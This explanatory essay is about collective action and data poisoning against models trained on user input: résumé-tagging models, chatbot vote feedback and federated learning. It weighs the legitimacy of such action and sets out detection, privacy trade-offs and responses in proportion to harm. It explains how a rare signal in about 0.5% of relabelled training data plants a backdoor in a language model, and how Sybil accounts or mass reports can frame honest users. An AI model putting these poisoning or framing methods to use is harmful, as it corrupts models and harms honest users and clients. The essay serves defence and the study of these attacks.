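Some users see nothing wrong with coordinating to change the data they supply and move a company's model in a direction they want. Researchers call this algorithmic collective action. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how large such a group has to be to succeed.

In their main example, freelancers upload résumés to a website, and a model tags each résumé with skills. The group wants the model to give a chosen tag to any résumé that contains a secret signal, such as an unusual dash. Members add the dash to their own résumés and change the label to the chosen tag. If α is the group's share of the data and the company's model fits the data perfectly, then

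success rate ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ

Here ξ is how often the signal already occurs in ordinary résumés. Δ measures how strongly the ordinary data contradicts the chosen tag when the signal is present, and is at most 1.

The rarity of the signal matters most. Suppose the group supplies one résumé in a thousand and Δ is 1. If one in 100,000 ordinary résumés already contains the dash, the success rate is at least 1 − 999 × 0.00001, or 99%. If one in a thousand does, the guaranteed minimum is close to zero, because ordinary résumés with the dash are about as common as the group's.

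Hardt and colleagues tested this with 25,000 real résumés and a small language model. Changing fewer than 125 of them, or 0.5%, was consistently enough to control the model's output when the dash was present. Members who could change only the text, and not the label, had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the chosen tag. Even then, they could get the tag onto the model's list of skills but couldn't reliably make it the first choice. Chatbot users are closer to members who could change both the text and the label, since they write the prompt and cast the vote.

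In these experiments, the researchers altered the résumés themselves rather than recruiting freelancers, so every "member" followed the instructions perfectly. Real groups also have to persuade people to join. In Hardt and colleagues' simple model of this, joining has a cost *c*, and nonmembers still get a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining is worthwhile once the success rate exceeds *c*/(1 − γ). If the cost is 0.2 and nonmembers get half the benefit, the threshold is 40%. A campaign might therefore attract few people for months and then grow very quickly, so a trainer shouldn't take sudden growth as proof of Sybil accounts.

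Later work examines the effects of having more than one group. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group that achieved nearly all of its aim alone could drop to nearly 25% when a second group was active. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, give formulas that let each group estimate its influence with only partial knowledge of the others' actions. They point out that real movements are usually split into many groups with overlapping aims. A trainer may therefore see similar input from several groups that have never been in contact.

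The first argument for calling this legitimate is that a company decides what its model optimises, while the people the model ranks or replaces usually have no say. Hardt and colleagues describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial", because members pursue their own interests where those differ from the company's. Battiloro and colleagues see such action as a complement to regulation. Such action can also be fairly harmless. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a strategy in which listeners edit their playlists together to influence a music service's recommendations. The strategy had little effect on the quality of the service or on other users' recommendations.

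The case for filtering it anyway is that the method works equally well for any group. The dash is technically a backdoor. If it makes the model list a freelancer who has never used Python as a Python developer, the client hires the wrong person and an honest Python developer loses the job. A group that supplies 0.5% of the data also has no mandate from the people who supply the rest. And a company can't tell from the votes alone whether a movement is 5,000 people or one person with 5,000 accounts.

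Both arguments have merit, but they mostly apply to different kinds of input. People who vote down a chatbot's imitations of living artists are reporting what they want, which is what the votes are for. A company has no good reason to treat those votes as poison, though it can avoid mistaking one organised group's view for the whole public's, perhaps by limiting the group's combined weight or by asking a random sample of users the same question. Labelling a résumé with a skill its owner lacks is different because the label is false.

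Being open about the aim doesn't make false input acceptable. Zhang and colleagues note that Poison Fountain's developer announces and discusses the service in its own Reddit community. But openness makes such input easier to find and gives the company somebody to negotiate with.

### How attackers provoke false alarms

An attacker can turn a detector against honest people, for example by making Sybil accounts imitate a chosen victim. Suppose an honest user rates ten videos on a site where ratings are public, and each Sybil copies eight of those ratings within a minute. SynchroTrap would measure the similarity between the victim and each Sybil as 8/(10 + 8 − 8) = 0.8. The Sybils then do something blatantly malicious, and the company suspends the whole group, including the victim.

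The order of the ratings would expose this trick, since the copies always come second. A company should suspect this trick when one account in a group always acts first and the rest follow, especially if the first account has a much longer history. The attack is also harder in a private chatbot, where strangers can't see how the victim votes.

A subtler attacker can hide among honest people who are already acting together. If 100 Sybils join 5,000 customers protesting the same change on the same day, a filter that discards the whole surge will discard 50 honest votes for every malicious one. Accepting the surge would let the Sybils in, and either result may suit the attacker.

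Attackers can also report people directly. Zhang and colleagues found that both sides of the dispute over AI on Reddit try to use the platform's moderation tools against each other. Members of pro-AI communities proposed reporting their opponents to Reddit's administrators and coordinating their votes. Members of anti-AI communities described reporting AI-generated images as spam, and some reposted AI-generated videos elsewhere to trigger automatic copyright detection.

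The copyright tactic is the most worrying, because it creates false evidence for an automatic system to find. Posts over several years also show interest in guilt by association. In 2023, the moderators of one anti-AI community said they were banning AI supporters by hand because their usual bots were down. In 2026, a member of a pro-AI community asked why the community didn't use a bot to ban members of anti-AI communities.

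This is weak evidence of how common the behaviour is. Only ten posts, five from each side, described a concrete action of this kind, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether the actions worked. The posts are also about moderation, not the detection of poisoned training data. But the people involved needed no technical skill, and a chatbot company that lets users report each other's shared prompts or votes should expect the same behaviour.

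To guard against false reports, the company should treat each report as another untrusted input. It can check how often a person's earlier reports were right, and count a burst of reports from one community as a single complaint. It should also require some evidence that doesn't come from the people reporting. These precautions will slow its response to real attacks, since honest witnesses to an attack will also report it in a burst.

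### The privacy cost of records

A company that judges people by their past behaviour has to keep a record of it. Votes on a chatbot's answers can reveal a person's politics, health or money worries, even without the text of the conversations. Looking for collusion requires more data, such as addresses, payment details and times of use. A method like NUTMEG may also require data on a rater's race, religion or sexuality. Anyone who steals the records, or obtains them through a court, gets all of this information about honest users too.

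The company can reduce the risk by storing less. For example, it might keep a count of a user's conflicts with the model and delete the conversations. It can also delete old records, but this weakens detection. Keeping three months of votes instead of twelve would roughly halve the number of standard deviations by which a bad record stands out.

In federated learning, secure aggregation protects participants by showing the server only the sum of their updates, which also prevents most checks on individuals. In a simple version, each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to their update and the other subtracts from theirs.

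Suppose A, B and C have updates of 2, 5 and −1. A and B share the secret number 10, A and C share −4, and B and C share 7. The first participant in each pair adds the shared number to their update.

| Participant | True update | Calculation | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 + 10 − 4 | 8 |
| B | 5 | 5 − 10 + 7 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −1 + 4 − 7 | −4 |
| Total | 6 | | 6 |

The total is right because every secret number cancels out, but the individual figures are useless to methods such as FLDetector, FoolsGold and FLForensics.

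A compromise is to apply secure aggregation within small groups and let the server compare the groups' totals. The server can then discard a suspicious group without learning what any member sent, but this also discards the group's honest members. If 1% of participants are malicious and the server forms groups of ten at random, about 9.6% of groups will contain an attacker, and discarding all of them would remove 8.6% of honest participants. UTrace instead uses cryptographic tracing, which needs no such groups.

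Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record from the finished model. A training method *M* has this property if, for any two datasets *d* and *d*′ that differ in a single record and any set of outcomes *S*,

P(*M*(*d*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε · P(*M*(*d*′) in *S*) + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ allows a small chance of exceeding the limit. The trainer usually caps how much each example can change the model at each step, then adds random noise.

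This also limits poisoning, and it requires no user histories. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of coordinated records grows. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, one vote can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.11. A hundred votes can change it by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is too large to be a useful limit.

The noise may still help more than this worst case suggests. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, simulated collective action on several datasets and found that differential privacy made it less effective. The cap weakened the group's influence on the model and the noise disrupted it, though a group could still succeed under strict privacy settings. Differential privacy affects freelancers seeking better treatment in the same way as attackers planting a backdoor, so a company that adopts it for privacy will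 also make its model less responsive to organised users. It usually makes the model less accurate as well.

### Matching the response to the harm of a mistake

How much evidence a company needs depends on what it plans to do. In the opening example, the detector flagged about 11 honest people for every attacker. Acting on that flag alone makes sense only if the benefit of stopping one attacker is at least 11 times the harm of wrongly acting against one honest person. Ignoring someone's votes for two weeks may meet that condition, but closing their account almost certainly won't.

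| Response | What a mistake costs an honest user | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower weight | Their votes count for less, usually without their knowledge | Yes, for future training |
| Quarantine | Their votes reach the model late | Yes, by releasing the votes |
| Human review | A stranger reads their conversations | No |
| Appeal | They spend time defending themselves and may have to prove who they are | No |
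| Ban | They lose the product and perhaps their saved work | Only partly |

Giving a user's votes less weight is a good response to weak evidence, because the company doesn't have to decide whether the user is guilty. Honest newcomers already accept lower weight in systems where trust takes time to earn. The danger is that nobody will notice a mistake. Halving the weight of one person's votes hardly matters, but doing it to everyone who writes in Swahili makes the model worse for all of them, and they won't know to complain.

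Reversing a suspect's labels, as Ilagan proposes for consistent trolls, is much riskier than discarding them. If the suspect is an honest member of a minority, discarding her vote removes one from her side, while reversing it also adds one to the other side. The trainer should reverse labels only for questions with a clear right answer, and only after checking some of the labels independently.

Quarantine does little harm when the company can wait. It suits sudden surges especially well, because a few days are often enough to find out whether a news story, a bug or a forum post caused them.

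Human review can settle many of the remaining cases, but at ten minutes each, the 10,890 flagged users in the example would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. An attacker can lengthen the queue by provoking extra false alarms. Reviewers may also repeat the detector's mistake if they all come from the majority. Given what Suvarna and colleagues found, a dispute about whether a post insults Muslims should go to at least some Muslim reviewers.

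People can appeal effectively only if they know the company has acted against them and why. But telling them also helps attackers learn what gave them away, and attackers can use a language model to write a hundred plausible appeals in a few minutes. A company can reveal the general reason, such as "many accounts voted the same way", without giving the threshold. It shouldn't judge its accuracy by how few people appeal, since hardly anyone will bother to appeal over a thumbs up. Thoroughly checking a random sample of flagged users gives a much better estimate, and comparing the results across languages and countries would show whether some honest groups are flagged more than others.

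A ban needs the strongest evidence and is rarely necessary to protect the model, because the company can stop training on someone's votes and still let them use the chatbot. Filtering honest data lowers accuracy, as SafetyMix showed for a run with only helpers, but taking away a tool that someone needs for work is a much more serious mistake. A ban also lets a real attacker know that they need to open a new account. Bans make most sense when the company has confirmed that one party controls many accounts, or when someone has used the product to do harm outside the training data.
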